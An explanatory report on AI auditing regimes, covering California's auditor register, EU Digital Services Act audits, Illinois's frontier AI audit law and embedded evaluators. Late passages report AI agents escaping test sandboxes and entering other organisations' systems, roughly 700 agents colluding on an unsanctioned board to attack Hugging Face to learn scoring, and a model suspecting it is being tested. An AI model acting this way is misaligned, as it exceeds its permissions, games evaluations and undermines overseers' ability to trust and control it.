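Accountants argue that they already have most of what a new profession would have to build, including exams, a code of ethics, rules for gathering evidence and boards that can take away a licence. When the UK government published its AI assurance roadmap, Esther Mallowah of ICAEW said the roadmap's focus on independence, competence and ethics matched the principles of the accountants' own code (ICAEW, *Trusted AI assurance roadmap outlines three quality assurance models*).

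California's legislature largely accepted this argument. Licensed accountants still have to register, but AB 1405 treats them as meeting its rules on report contents and independence if they follow their profession's rules. These include state accountancy law and the ethics code and attestation standards of the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA). Their reports must also address the subjects AB 1405 requires.

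There is a reasonable case for this. Covered audits examine internal controls, which accountants routinely check. Making accountants follow two overlapping sets of independence rules would add cost without making them much more independent.

But the exemption also covers the law's requirement that an audit team have the expertise the job needs. Accountants' own code requires competence too, so a firm without anyone who understands machine learning should hire an expert or turn the job down. Enforcing this is difficult. If the agency finds that an accountant in good standing has broken the law, it has to notify the California Board of Accountancy, which investigates. The board can judge whether an accountant kept proper records, but it may be less able to judge whether a test of a language model made sense.

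Technical specialists have the opposite problem. They can find flaws in a model, but many have never worked under a professional code, and no professional body can bar them from practising. Research that the UK government commissioned from the Alan Turing Institute suggests a division of labour, with governance audits depending more on skills such as leadership and strategy, and technical assessments needing deeper knowledge of complex AI systems. It also found that both kinds of auditor must be able to judge a system's effects on society, which isn't a standard part of training in accountancy or computer science. Audit firms mostly train their own staff, because few outside courses are practical enough and the relevant ones are expensive.

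For the supermarket, an accountant could check whether managers followed the hiring policy, and a data scientist could check the ranking software. The person who signs the opinion needs to understand both checks well enough to notice when their findings contradict each other.

### Who inspects finished audits?

In finance, PCAOB inspectors check auditors' work after it is finished. They select audits of listed companies, read the auditors' files and decide whether the evidence supported the opinion. Audit firms know that any of these files could be chosen, even if the client was happy with the result.

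AI auditing has only parts of a system for checking auditors. Accreditation bodies review certifiers' files and watch some of their audits, but for ISO/IEC 42001 those audits examine how a company manages AI rather than the models themselves. The New York State Comptroller's staff rechecked some published bias audits, but only as part of auditing the city agency. Nobody routinely rechecks AI auditors' work.

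California's register won't change that by itself. Under AB 1405, the agency may investigate an auditor after someone reports a violation, but the law doesn't provide for random inspections. New York also waited for complaints and received few. California may get even fewer about lenient audits, because the audited company may be the only party besides the auditor that sees the report, and it has reason to complain only if it thinks the audit was too harsh.

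The auditor's own employees are the most likely source of useful complaints. They know which tests the firm skipped, and the law forbids the firm from silencing them or punishing them for reporting it. An auditor who breaks the rules can, after being given a chance to fix the problem, be removed from the register and referred to the Attorney General. AB 1405 doesn't specify a penalty for selling covered audits without registering, although the Attorney General could probably act under general consumer law.

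Random inspections wouldn't have to be very frequent to deter false passes. The audit firm tempted to give its vendor a false pass would break even at a 5 per cent chance of discovery. If inspectors rechecked one audit in ten and recognised half of the false passes they saw, the chance would be 5 per cent. Rechecking one in five would raise it to 10 per cent, and the firm could then expect to lose money by giving a false pass.

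Inspectors would need the evidence as it stood at the time of the audit, because the vendor may have replaced the model since. AB 1405 requires auditors to keep the documents behind their results for at least ten years, but these won't be enough to rerun a test unless the auditor also saved the data and the version of the model. Inspections may be easier to begin under SB 813. The agency has until January 2028 to write the criteria for verification organisations, and it could require every applicant to open a random sample of finished audits to inspection.

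## What do published audit reports tell the reader?

Without routine inspections, outsiders have to judge an audit by what the audited company publishes. That can be anything from a badge on a website to several hundred pages.

### From a badge to a full report

Suppose the vendor of the supermarket's ranking software has paid for an audit. It could announce the result in five ways.

| What the vendor releases | What a reader can check | What stays hidden |
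|---|---|---|
| A seal, such as "independently audited" | Whether the issuer exists and confirms the seal | What the auditor examined and found |
| A press statement | Whether it matches the report, if the report is public | Any findings the vendor left out |
| A summary of results | Whether the arithmetic is right | Where the data came from and what else the auditor tested |
| A redacted report | Whether the conclusions follow from the evidence the auditor describes | Whatever the vendor removed |
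| A full report | The auditor's whole argument, including its weak points | The data and working files |

New York's posted summaries belong in the third row. Under California's new law, the auditee doesn't have to release anything. A reader can't rerun the tests even with a full report, so a dishonest auditor could still get away with inventing them.

Press statements can mislead readers even when they are frank. Meta (2024) reported five adverse findings from its first audits under the EU's Digital Services Act, and said it had fixed two of them. One was that Facebook Dating hadn't let users turn off recommendations based on their activity in Meta's apps. *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (Holznagel, 2025) lists 14 provisions of the Act on which Facebook's auditor, Ernst & Young (EY), reached no conclusion. Someone who knew only about the five findings might assume that Facebook had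 met all its other duties.

### Europe's yearly platform audits

The Digital Services Act is the best source of published reports. Article 37 requires a yearly independent audit of every online platform and search engine with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The audits cover much more than AI, but several of the duties they check concern algorithms. A platform must explain the main factors behind its recommendations, offer at least one feed that doesn't rely on profiling, and avoid using profiling to target adverts at minors. It must also assess and reduce the "systemic risks" of its service, including risks to fundamental rights, public debate and public health.

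The platform chooses and pays the auditor, within limits that *Beyond Self-Reporting* (Zornetta, 2026) describes. Contingent fees are banned, and the auditor can't have sold the platform non-audit services in the previous 12 months and can't stay for more than ten years in a row. The platform has to check these conditions itself before hiring an auditor. A firm that audits the platform's accounts is still eligible.

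The European Commission's 2023 regulation on these audits requires reasonable assurance, the higher of the two usual levels. For each duty, the auditor reaches one of three conclusions:

- **Positive:** the platform complied.
- **Positive with comments:** the platform complied, but the auditor recommends improvements or has remarks about the platform's own benchmarks.
- **Negative:** the platform didn't comply.

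In a DSA audit, one negative conclusion makes the overall opinion negative. Deloitte's *Spotlight on Year 1 DSA Audit Outcomes* counts 178 obligations in the first round. If a platform had 100 obligations and an independent 99 per cent chance of meeting each one, it would have a 63 per cent chance of a negative opinion. Readers therefore learn very little from the overall opinion and more from the separate conclusions.

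A platform that gets anything less than a positive opinion has a month to reply in an "audit implementation report". It must either adopt the auditor's recommendations or explain why it hasn't and describe any alternative measures. It must publish both the audit report and its reply within three months of receiving the audit report. The public versions may leave out confidential or security-sensitive information, but the Commission and the national regulator get the complete versions and the reasons for any omissions. Google (2025), for example, labels its published report on Google Play a "Non-Confidential Version".

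The Commission added ChatGPT to the list of very large search engines in August 2026 (Peers, 2026, *Digital Services Act*). The extra duties apply from the end of December, according to Telecompaper's *ChatGPT, Roblox, Reddit designated under EU's Digital Services Act*. The auditor then has a year to finish the first audit report, so the public probably won't see it before late 2027 or early 2028.

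### What a usable report contains

A reader needs at least eight pieces of information to judge an audit. The EU's rules cover most of them.

| What the report states | Why a reader needs it | What the EU's rules require |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | A pass on one duty doesn't extend to the others | A full list of the duties audited, and the period |
| Criteria | "Timely" could mean an hour or a month | The criteria for each duty, and how large an error must be to matter |
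| Methods | Reading a policy is weaker evidence than testing a product | The planned tests, any later changes and the reasons for the sample size |
| Access | An auditor can't judge what the company withheld | The agreed procedure for requesting data |
| Findings | An overall grade hides individual failures | A reasoned conclusion on each duty |
| Limits | Readers may mistake a gap for a pass | The reason for any missing conclusion |
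| Who paid | A paid auditor has a reason to be lenient | The contract with the platform, and evidence of independence |
| What the auditee did next | A finding helps nobody if the company ignores it | The platform's separate reply |

Few other AI auditors have to disclose this much, but the reports still vary widely. KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) found that some included a table of testing methods, while others didn't consistently explain how the auditor had tested each duty. DSA Observatory's *DSA Audits* compared how eight platforms' reports covered influencer marketing and found that auditors documented compliance with the same rule in significantly different ways.

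### The auditors and their opinions

EY, Deloitte and KPMG carried out 17 of the first 19 audits, according to *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (Albert, 2025). For the other two, X hired FTI Consulting and Wikipedia hired the specialist firm Holistic AI. Zornetta notes that many of the accounting firms already did business with the platforms they audited.

KPMG compared the first two rounds.

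| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Services with a published report | 19 | 23 |
| Services with a negative overall opinion | 16 | 19 |
| Conclusions on single duties: positive | 72% | 79% |
| Positive with comments | 17% | 15% |
| Negative | 11% | 6% |

In 2025 only Stripchat, a pornography site, got a fully positive audit opinion. Snapchat got a positive opinion with comments, and Facebook and Instagram got no overall opinion. Temu and XNXX should also have published reports but hadn't by December 2025.

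Some of the drop from 11 to 6 per cent is probably progress. But KPMG audits some of these platforms itself, and its percentages seem to leave out duties on which the auditor reached no conclusion. If an auditor switches from "negative" to "no conclusion", the figures improve even if the platform hasn't changed.

Figures for single platforms can also mislead. Wikipedia had no negative conclusions in 2024 but the highest share of any service in 2025. Its auditor gave one conclusion for each article of the Act, and KPMG counted each conclusion once for every duty in that article, so a single failure could count several times.

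The audits found problems, mostly with duties that an auditor can time or count. When someone reports illegal content, the platform must promptly tell them what it decided and how to challenge the decision. In 2025, 43 per cent of the conclusions on this duty were negative, up from 15 per cent a year earlier. Zornetta found that auditors in the first round also identified material inaccuracies in nearly all the platforms' transparency reports, whose figures the public had no way to check. However, few auditors systematically compared the reports with the EU's public database of moderation decisions, which could have revealed further discrepancies.

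### The same duty, tested differently

Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Checkbox*, compared how auditors tested the same duties on four platforms in 2024.

| Platform and auditor | Do users control their recommendations? | Does the platform avoid profiling minors for adverts? |
|---|---|---|
| YouTube (EY) | The auditor compared recommendations before and after changing the settings | The auditor reported that YouTube identified minors with "reasonable accuracy", but gave no figure |
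| Facebook and Instagram (EY) | The auditor checked that the setting existed and was easy to reach | The auditor relied on the age that users state |
| TikTok (KPMG) | The auditor couldn't tell whether the settings had worked throughout the period | The auditor reached no conclusion on the wider duty to protect minors, so TikTok's ability to identify them went unexamined |

TikTok received negative conclusions where its auditor, KPMG, admitted such limits, while the other platforms received positive ones. KPMG may have applied a stricter test by asking whether a setting had worked all year, not only on the day it was tested. Someone who read only the conclusions might therefore think that TikTok gave its users less control, even if it did not.

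Under Meta's definition, a 13-year-old who enters a false birth date counts as an adult. EY accepted this definition partly because the Commission tells auditors in its rules to base their criteria on the platform's own benchmarks. According to Holznagel, EY's criteria for Facebook were the text of the Act plus Meta's definitions of unclear words, and EY's contract ruled out opinions on what the law means. He argues that an auditor who works this way checks whether a platform follows its own reading of the law, although Article 37 requires the auditor to check whether the platform follows the law itself.

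Campaigners had complained, for example, that when Facebook users chose the feed without profiling, their choice didn't last. EY didn't raise this as a problem in its report, and its criteria didn't require the choice to last.

Publishing the benchmarks is still useful because people who consider them too lenient can dispute specific numbers. The reports revealed that Facebook defines a "timely" answer to a complaint as one within 72 hours, and that a user can break the rules seven times in a year before Facebook blocks them, and then only for 24 hours.

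The reports are weakest on the algorithms. In its 2024 report on YouTube, EY declined to give "any form of assurance on the design, operation, and monitoring" of the algorithmic systems, and KPMG and Deloitte included similar statements in theirs. In 2025, KPMG found no negative conclusions on the articles about recommender systems. Those articles mainly require platforms to explain their recommendations and offer a choice of feed, so a platform could meet both requirements and still recommend videos about extreme dieting to teenagers.

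Solarova and colleagues want auditors to run sock-puppet audits, with accounts that behave like different users, including minors. They acknowledge that they read only the public versions of the reports, so the confidential annexes may describe more testing.

### Duties that nobody had defined

Auditors had the most trouble with systemic risk. The Act requires platforms to assess and reduce systemic risks, such as those to public debate, but does not define an acceptable level of risk.

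Most auditors responded by checking procedures. Albert read all 19 reports from 2024 and found that auditors mainly asked whether a platform had a documented process, and whether it had matched each risk to a measure for reducing it. Platforms must also assess risks before launching a feature that could have a "critical impact". The auditors of AliExpress, Booking.com and Google Search recommended clearer policies on when such an assessment is needed. In these recommendations, none of the auditors named a feature that should have been assessed and wasn't. To do that, they would have had to decide what "critical" means.

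In 2025, auditors gave an unqualified positive conclusion on the main duty to assess risks in 32 per cent of cases. They added comments in 45 per cent, reached no conclusion in 18 per cent and found a failure in 5 per cent. The comments suggest that auditors had doubts but no agreed standard for finding a failure.

Auditors are understandably cautious when they have to give reasonable assurance without a benchmark. But the European Commission's rules require them to go beyond checking procedures and analyse whether the platform identified its risks appropriately and whether its measures are "reasonable, proportionate and effective".

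Auditors also withheld conclusions on duties that the Commission was already investigating. The European Contact Group, a coalition of large audit firms, advised its members to do this in many such cases, because the Commission might hold evidence the auditor hadn't seen. Albert thinks the firms also feared legal trouble if the Commission later contradicted them. In the first round, AliExpress, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok got no conclusion on systemic risk because of these investigations.

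Holznagel finds nothing in Article 37 that allows this. EY reported that Meta had cooperated fully, so EY did not lack access. The practice gives readers the least information about the duties that most worry regulators. An auditor that fears being contradicted could publish a conclusion based on its own evidence and state that the Commission may have more.

### How X replied to its auditor

By contrast, X's first auditor, FTI Consulting (2024), gave conclusions on systemic risk even though the Commission had opened an investigation in December 2023. It examined X from March to August 2024.

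In one of its negative conclusions, FTI said it had seen no evidence that X had assessed the risks from its recommender systems and other features "in a robust and effective way". For example, X's policy was to leave some borderline posts up but show them to fewer people. X treated this policy purely as a way to reduce risk, although leaving the posts up could also create risk. FTI recommended that X fully assess the risks of each recommender system, measure how well the systems worked as safeguards, and assess the policy separately.

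X's *Audit Implementation Report* (2024) followed a month later. X refused to carry out these recommendations because the Commission was still investigating and might interpret the law differently from FTI. X adopted some easier ones, such as fixing a contact page that had made it hard for authorities to find the right form.

For the 2025 audit, X replaced FTI with BDO (2025), a member of the European Contact Group. BDO followed the group's advice and gave no conclusion where the Commission was investigating. Nothing in the Act forbids the switch, and changing auditors regularly can protect independence. X may have had reasons it didn't publish. But readers of the 2025 report can't learn whether X fixed the problems FTI found. KPMG reports that X received no negative conclusion on any single duty that year, though BDO still gave a negative overall opinion because of the number of investigations.

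FTI's audit is also open to criticism. FTI found that X gave researchers the access to public data that the Digital Services Act requires, but the European Commission reached the preliminary view that X did not. In December 2025, the Commission fined X €120 million for breaching transparency duties.

### The 2026 reports

Platforms began publishing the third round of Digital Services Act reports in late 2026. Scott and Jahangir (2026) noted on 1 December that some reports were still missing, in *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports*.

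The new reports show that a vague duty is easier to audit once a regulator has explained it. In July 2025 the Commission published guidelines on protecting minors, and most platforms now compare their practices with them. Pornhub again refused to verify the age of all its users, arguing that this would push people towards less safe sites and threaten adults' privacy. Its auditor, FTI, rejected the argument and found Pornhub non-compliant on protecting minors for the second year running. Readers can follow this dispute because the company's reasons and the auditor's answer are both public.

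The companies' own risk assessments, which they publish alongside the audits, still contain figures that are hard to interpret. TikTok reported that it had labelled 75.7 million videos as AI-generated in a year. Scott and Jahangir point out that it was unclear whether this was all the AI-generated content on the platform, so readers can't tell how much TikTok missed.

### Auditors who choose their own subjects

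National audit offices choose what to examine, and the bodies they audit can't switch to another auditor after a bad report. In 2022 the Netherlands Court of Audit, the country's national audit office, examined nine algorithms that public bodies were using. Only three met all its basic requirements. The six that failed included a police system for predicting where crime was likely to happen. The problems included weak control over how an algorithm performed, a risk of bias and a risk of unauthorised access.

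The Court named each algorithm and the body that used it. It had also published its audit framework the year before, so the criteria didn't come from the organisations it audited. That makes the report much easier to use than one in which the auditee defined "timely". But the Court didn't choose the nine algorithms at random, so the result doesn't mean that two-thirds of Dutch government algorithms would fail.

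In 2024 the Court published a wider survey, which counted 433 AI systems at 70 government organisations. Only 5 per cent of them were in the public register of algorithms, and the organisations hadn't assessed the risks of more than half. The survey relied on the organisations' own answers, so it is better evidence of their record-keeping than of how well the systems work.

This kind of audit would be hard to extend to private companies. A national audit office can examine a ministry because parliament wants to know how the ministry spends public money, but the office usually has no power to examine a supermarket's software vendor.

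### The case for keeping some of it secret

Companies have good reasons not to publish everything. A full report on a recommender system could reveal to competitors how the system weighs different signals. Full reports could also help people evade safeguards. If an auditor wrote that a spam filter ignores accounts sending fewer than 50 messages an hour, spammers would stay below that limit.

Publication may also make staff less candid. An engineer who expects the press to quote their interview will probably say less about a known flaw, and the company's lawyers may insist on it. This objection is strongest for voluntary audits, because a company that dislikes publicity can choose not to have one. It is weaker under the Digital Services Act, since platforms must be audited and can't refuse the auditor access.

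Splitting the report into a public layer and a confidential one answers most of these objections. The spam filter's auditor could publish the criteria, the number of messages tested and the error rate, and give the limit of 50 messages only to the regulator. The pymetrics audit similarly kept source code and data private but made the findings public. The Digital Services Act and Illinois's law on the largest AI developers both allow companies to redact the public version.

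This arrangement is weak because the company makes the cuts and outsiders can't easily challenge them. A journalist asked the Commission for X's 2023 risk assessment, the kind of document FTI had to judge. X had published a version with parts removed. The Commission refused even to consider releasing the assessment, arguing that disclosure could harm X's commercial interests, the investigation and an independent audit, according to Digital Watch's *European Ombudsman criticises Commission over X risk report access*.

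The European Ombudsman (2026), who handles complaints about EU institutions, rejected this blanket refusal. She reasoned that the law is meant to make such reports public, so the Commission should have considered which parts needed protection. The Commission didn't follow her recommendation. Agence Europe's *European Ombudsman confirms maladministration by Commission* dates her final decision to 7 May, when the assessment was more than two and a half years old.

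Regulators could make redactions easier to trust without revealing any secrets. Each redaction could carry a label stating its reason, such as "security" or "personal data". The auditor, who has seen the full text, could also state in the public version whether the missing passages would change a reader's view of the conclusions.

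## How will the largest AI developers be audited?

Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, have more to redact than most companies. New York's bias audits test whether software treats groups of people alike, whereas lawmakers who want audits of frontier developers worry mainly that a model could help somebody build a weapon, carry out a cyberattack by itself or escape its developer's control.

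State legislators have tried to require audits of the largest AI developers since California's SB 1047, which failed in 2024, according to *Independent AI auditors have a recruitment problem* (Irwin, 2026). The first draft of New York's RAISE Act, a safety law for large AI developers, also required audits, but the requirement was removed before the governor signed the act. Illinois finally passed an audit requirement in 2026. That year, several developers disclosed that their own models had got out of control during tests. Anthropic, for example, reported four cases in which its Claude models reached the internet from a test and entered other organisations' systems without permission, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026).

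### Few companies, rare disasters

Thousands of employers might need a bias audit, but only a handful of companies train frontier models. An audit firm whose only clients were two of these companies, each paying the same fees, would lose half its income if one left, so it would have a strong reason to keep both happy. Having so few companies to audit also helps, because a regulator could recheck every audit instead of a sample.

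Frontier developers also have better reasons for secrecy than vendors of hiring software. Anthropic explains in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that some of its safety information could help malicious actors, and that details of its training and computing power are commercially sensitive.

The biggest change is that the supermarket's auditor had 1,000 real applicants to count, whereas an auditor assessing the risk of an AI-assisted pandemic has no past cases to study. An auditor would need about 30 million random tests without a failure to conclude, with 95 per cent confidence, that a model gives usable help with a weapon in no more than one of every ten million conversations. Auditors therefore have to rely on less direct evidence, such as what the model can do, how well its safeguards resist deliberate attacks and whether staff follow the company's safety rules.

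### What Illinois requires

In 2026, Illinois became the first US state to require large AI developers to have a yearly independent audit. California and New York already had safety laws for these developers, but without that requirement (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* passed the House by 110 votes to none and the Senate by 52 to 5 (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*, 2026), and the governor signed it on 6 July 2026.

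The audit is compulsory for a "large frontier developer". A company becomes one if it meets two conditions:

- It has trained, or started training, a general-purpose model using more than 10²⁶ calculations, including any later fine-tuning.
- It and its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

A start-up that spends billions on training before it sells anything would escape the audit, however capable its model.

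The Act covers only "catastrophic risk", meaning a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading human control. An Illinois audit therefore won't show whether a chatbot discriminates against women or leaks people's medical details.

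From 1 January 2028, a large developer must publish and follow a "frontier AI framework", a document describing how it handles these risks. The framework must cover ten subjects, including the thresholds at which the company considers a model dangerous, the safeguards it then applies, the security of unreleased models and the risks of using models inside the company. From the same date, the developer must hire an outside auditor every year. A company that becomes a large developer later has 90 days before the duty applies.

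The auditor checks compliance with the part of the Act that contains the framework rules. This is a compliance review rather than an adequacy review, in the terms used earlier for company policies. Suppose a developer's framework says it will add safeguards to any model that scores above 50 per cent on a test of laboratory skills useful for making a virus. If a new model scores 48 per cent and the developer releases it without the safeguards, the auditor would find that the developer complied, even if most virologists thought the limit should have been 30 per cent.

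A developer could therefore make its audit easier by raising the limit to 60, but the Act requires it to publish any material change to its framework, with a justification, within 30 days.

### What the auditor reports, and to whom

The auditor's report under the Illinois Act must include:

- whether the developer has "substantially complied", with an explanation of any material deviation and recommendations for improvement where applicable
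- a detailed assessment of the company's internal controls, including whether it has appointed senior people to apply them and given them the power to do so
- the audit's methods and the kind of information the auditor reviewed
- the people who took part, any conflicts of interest they had and how the auditor manages such conflicts
- the lead auditor's signature

The assessment of controls may be the most useful part. In the supermarket audit, the named manager had no say over the software, and an Illinois auditor would have to look for the same problem at a frontier developer. But the Act doesn't require the developer to carry out the auditor's recommendations.

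The Act's independence rules forbid the auditor and the developer from having a financial interest in each other, and the fee can't depend on the result. The developer still chooses and pays the auditor. The Act doesn't limit how long an auditor can stay, require a cooling-off period for staff who move between the auditor and the developer, or explicitly ban a firm from auditing a system it helped to design. It requires audits to be consistent with "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". In accounting, those would stop a firm from reviewing its own work, but frontier AI auditing has no equivalent standards yet, so a court might have to decide what this requirement adds to the explicit rules.

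The auditor is entitled to all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of anything the developer published under the Act. The developer may require the auditor to work on its premises, and may restrict copying, note-taking and the removal of documents. The Act doesn't specifically require the auditor to test a model.

Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a high-level summary and a redacted copy. The developer makes the redactions itself, and may remove what is necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It must describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns allow.

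The state receives the same redacted copy as the public. The Illinois Emergency Management Agency and the Attorney General can ask for access to the report, but the Act allows the developer to redact that version too. A separate section exempts any unredacted report they hold from freedom of information requests, so the Illinois General Assembly evidently thought they might have one, but it gave neither an explicit right to obtain it. The Attorney General could probably demand the full text during a lawsuit, but would first have to suspect a violation from the redacted copy.

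Only the Attorney General can sue. Violations include failing to commission the audit and failing to follow the framework. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. For a company with $500 million in annual revenue, $1 million is 0.2 per cent of that revenue. The first reports may take a while, because the Act sets a date for the duty to begin but no deadline for the auditor to finish.

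### What six companies promised the White House

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed a two-page accord on "super intelligence", the term Trump now uses for AI. It commits companies that train and deploy frontier models to four layers of control:

1. The company monitors its models' abilities and behaviour during training and use.
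2. An internal team checks that this monitoring works and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An outsider checks the same controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives the reports and oversees the repairs.

For the third layer, the signatories promised to "partner with an independent external auditor or evaluator", who is to assess whether the controls, monitoring and detection are "operating as intended", according to the text quoted in Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026).

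That sentence sets no minimum access, timetable or duty to publish, and it lets each company decide what it "intended". Desai, who heads an assurance firm, adds in *Schellman CEO* (2026) that the accord does not define who is qualified to do the assessment, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could therefore keep the same promise with assessments of very different quality. Desai's firm sells accredited AI assurance and would benefit from stricter definitions, but the omissions are plain from the accord's text.

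The accord creates no legal duties. According to Mascellino, Trump called it morally binding and told reporters that AI companies should police themselves. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarizes the terms as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and self-policing. But the signatories agreed to meet regularly to develop standards, and accepted that it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law. The fourth layer could also matter more than it seems, because a board committee that receives an auditor's written warning can't later claim it didn't know.

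### Bills in Congress

No federal law requires these audits yet. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a 269-page discussion draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte unveils bipartisan AI framework*, 2026). The following month Obernolte introduced a narrower bill drawn from it (Baeza Garcia, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*, 2026).

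This bill, the FRONTIER Act, would set national rules on transparency, incident reporting, catastrophic risk and independent audits, with heavier duties for larger developers, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). For the very largest developers, the auditor would judge whether the company's risk management practices are good enough, as well as whether it follows them. In the virus example, the auditor could object to the 50 per cent limit itself.

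OpenAI supports the audit requirement (CBS News, *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*, 2026). But none of the 11 AI bills that cleared committee over the summer had reached the House floor by 17 September (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). In November Irwin considered the FRONTIER Act unlikely to pass in this Congress, which ends in early January 2027. If it fails to pass, its sponsors would have to reintroduce it. Two other members of Congress, Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, are working on their own bill.

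The bill's sponsors want uniform national rules partly to avoid a patchwork of state ones. Illinois's Act already lets a developer comply by following a federal law instead, if the state has designated that law and the law requires independent audits at least substantially equivalent to Illinois's own.

Massachusetts may go further, and sooner. According to Irwin, a bill before its legislature would require yearly compliance audits and an independent evaluation of each model's catastrophic risks about every four months. California's two new laws regulate auditors but don't require any developer to hire one.

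### Four levels of assurance

The most detailed proposal for these audits is *Frontier AI Auditing*, which Brundage and colleagues published in January 2026. They want auditors to cover four kinds of risk: deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by the AI, theft of models or data, and social harms such as addiction to chatbots or encouragement of self-harm. This scope is much wider than Illinois's definition of catastrophe.

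They also propose four "AI Assurance Levels", or AALs, so that readers can tell a brief check from a deep one.

| Level | What the auditor can do | Feasible now? |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Reach conclusions mainly about a particular system, relying heavily on what the company provides | Yes, this matches the best current practice |
| AAL-2 | See more non-public information, rely less on the company's statements and assess risks across the whole company | A near-term goal for the most advanced developers |
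| AAL-3 | Take still less on trust while examining the full range of relevant systems, processes and risks | Not yet |
| AAL-4 | Rule out any significant deception by the company | Not yet |

Suppose a developer has released one model but uses a more capable one internally to write its code. An auditor at the first level might examine only the released model and never learn about the other. An auditor at the second level could compare records of how the company allocated its computers with the list of models it had disclosed, and ask staff about any gap. But staff could lie and records could be false. The auditor could confidently rule out a hidden model only at the fourth level, and nobody yet knows how to do that at a reasonable cost.

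Audits at higher levels need deeper access. Depending on the scope and level, the auditor might interview staff and examine a model's internals, records of how the company trained it, and minutes of meetings where safety decisions were made. If some information is too sensitive to share, an AI system could summarise it for the auditor. This might protect secrets, but the auditor would have to trust the summary.

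Brundage and colleagues want standard contract terms, so that developers can't shop around for the auditor who asks for the least. They also call for urgent work on ways to pay auditors that depend less on the auditee. Reports would have a standard structure covering scope, assurance level, conclusions, reasoning and recommendations. The public could get a summary or a redacted version, as in Illinois, but directors, executives and in some cases regulators would get the full text.

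Finally, they want a non-profit "auditor of auditors", modelled on the PCAOB. The government would approve its standards, and the body could revoke an auditor's accreditation. Illinois created no such body. Many of the proposal's contributors work for organisations that evaluate AI models or set standards for audits, so they have a professional interest in more auditing. They deserve credit for admitting that the two highest levels aren't yet feasible, since this limits what any of them can sell.

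### What outside reviewers have seen

In July 2026, a group of OpenAI's agents broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face during a cybersecurity test. METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, reported in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board and that about 700 of them had joined the attack (*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...*, 2026). Their main motive seemed to be learning how the test was scored, not stealing the answers.

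Nobody with an ordinary account could have discovered this. To count the agents and judge their motives, METR must have used records of what the agents wrote and did, which companies don't normally show outsiders. It was also able to publish conclusions that embarrassed OpenAI. But METR investigated a single incident after the damage was done. An audit would also have to judge the company's practices against fixed criteria, preferably before anything went wrong.

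Developers have since promised reviewers more regular access. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to giving a team of outside evaluators "employee-like access". In October, Anthropic began giving this access to METR, which sent six staff and will publish the results of its risk assessments. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture.

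OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on 16 November, including METR and Apollo Research. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, considers the work valuable and the partners credible, but finds that the arrangement falls short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had pledged in September. OpenAI said the agreements fulfil the White House accord, which is plausible because the accord requires so little.

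### Close colleagues

Evaluators have set out their own conditions in *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter from the AI Evaluator Forum with more than 100 signatories. They want control over what they write and freedom to describe their access and the terms of their work. They say a developer shouldn't own or govern the organisation that evaluates it, do other significant business with it or pay it according to its findings. The letter also recommends that each company have several evaluators, who can tell readers where they disagree.

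Critics think even these conditions do not cover the closest ties. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges points out that accountants would normally have to withdraw from an audit of someone they had lived with or dated. METR is also small, and Anthropic can end its access at any time.

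The objection about access seems the most serious. An embedded evaluator who publishes a harsh report may not be invited back, whereas banks can't dismiss their supervisors. Anthropic says an evaluator shouldn't depend on the company financially or operationally, and an evaluator whose access can be revoked doesn't seem to fully meet that test. METR's report on the OpenAI agents is some evidence that it will publish bad news, though that report was about a different company and came before OpenAI signed the November agreement.

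*Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) traces similar ties through the evaluators' funders and former jobs. For example, one forum member's chief executive used to advise OpenAI on policy and ethics. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) argues that the forum's detailed independence standard overlooks recent employment, past consulting and pending job offers. Bak-Coleman imagines an evaluator who gives his shares in a developer to his sister and then receives a generous job offer from the company during the evaluation.

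None of this shows that an evaluator has softened a finding. In a field this small, almost everyone qualified has worked with almost everyone else, so a legal right of access would help more than stricter rules about friendships. With that right in place, a developer could no longer punish a bad report by ending the arrangement. Illinois gives auditors a right to the evidence, but the developer can still hire a different firm the next year.

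### Models that suspect a test

Some models can tell, or at least guess, when somebody is testing them. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026), the UK AI Security Institute reported that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96 per cent of cases that it might be in a test of its alignment, meaning whether it behaves as its developers intend.

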